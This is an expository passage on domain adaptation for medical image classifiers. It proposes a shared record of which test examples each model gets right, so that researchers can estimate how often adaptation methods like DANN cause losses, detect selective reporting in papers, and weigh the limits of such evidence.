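Results by group should cover the groups that doctors already care about, such as rare tumour types. To find other groups, the record should store which test examples each model gets right. Salaudeen's search needed at least 610 models for the tumour patches and 1,010 for VLCS. Most teams will never train that many on one dataset, but many teams could contribute to a shared file. Storing one bit per patch for each of 944 models on hospital 4's 129,838 patches takes about 15 megabytes. Anyone could also use the file to count how many predictions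 adaptation corrected and how many it made wrong.

### Which questions a record could settle

Such a record would give the first estimate of how often a particular method does harm across a defined set of domains. The re-tests so far used whichever benchmarks were available. Researchers could also fit a rule to 40 of the pairs, using distance, the kind of shift or both, and test whether it predicts losses on the other 20. Kashyap's correlations and Liu's comparison measure drops in unadapted models, so neither shows whether distance or the kind of shift predicts negative transfer.

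Comparing the record with published papers would measure selective reporting. If DANN lost on 30% of randomly drawn pairs but on only 10% of similar pairs in papers that propose variants of it, the difference would be hard to explain without some selection of pairs, settings or results. The comparison would not show at which stage the selection happened.

The record would be much weaker evidence of what causes the losses. Losses might be more common on pairs with changed labelling because those pairs also have smaller datasets. Testing this would require changing one factor and holding the rest fixed, as Cai and colleagues did by leaving out education. A random sample of 20 hospitals supports conclusions only about hospitals like those 20, which excludes a hospital that starts using a new stain next year. Two hospitals with identical unlabelled images can also need opposite decisions about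 whether to adapt.

The results would also become outdated, because a loss with a ResNet-50 may not occur with a newer network. Once developers tune their methods on the published pairs, results on those pairs will make the methods look safer than they are. The organisers could keep some pairs secret and run new methods on them, as many prediction contests do, but they would have to keep finding new hospitals willing to label slides.
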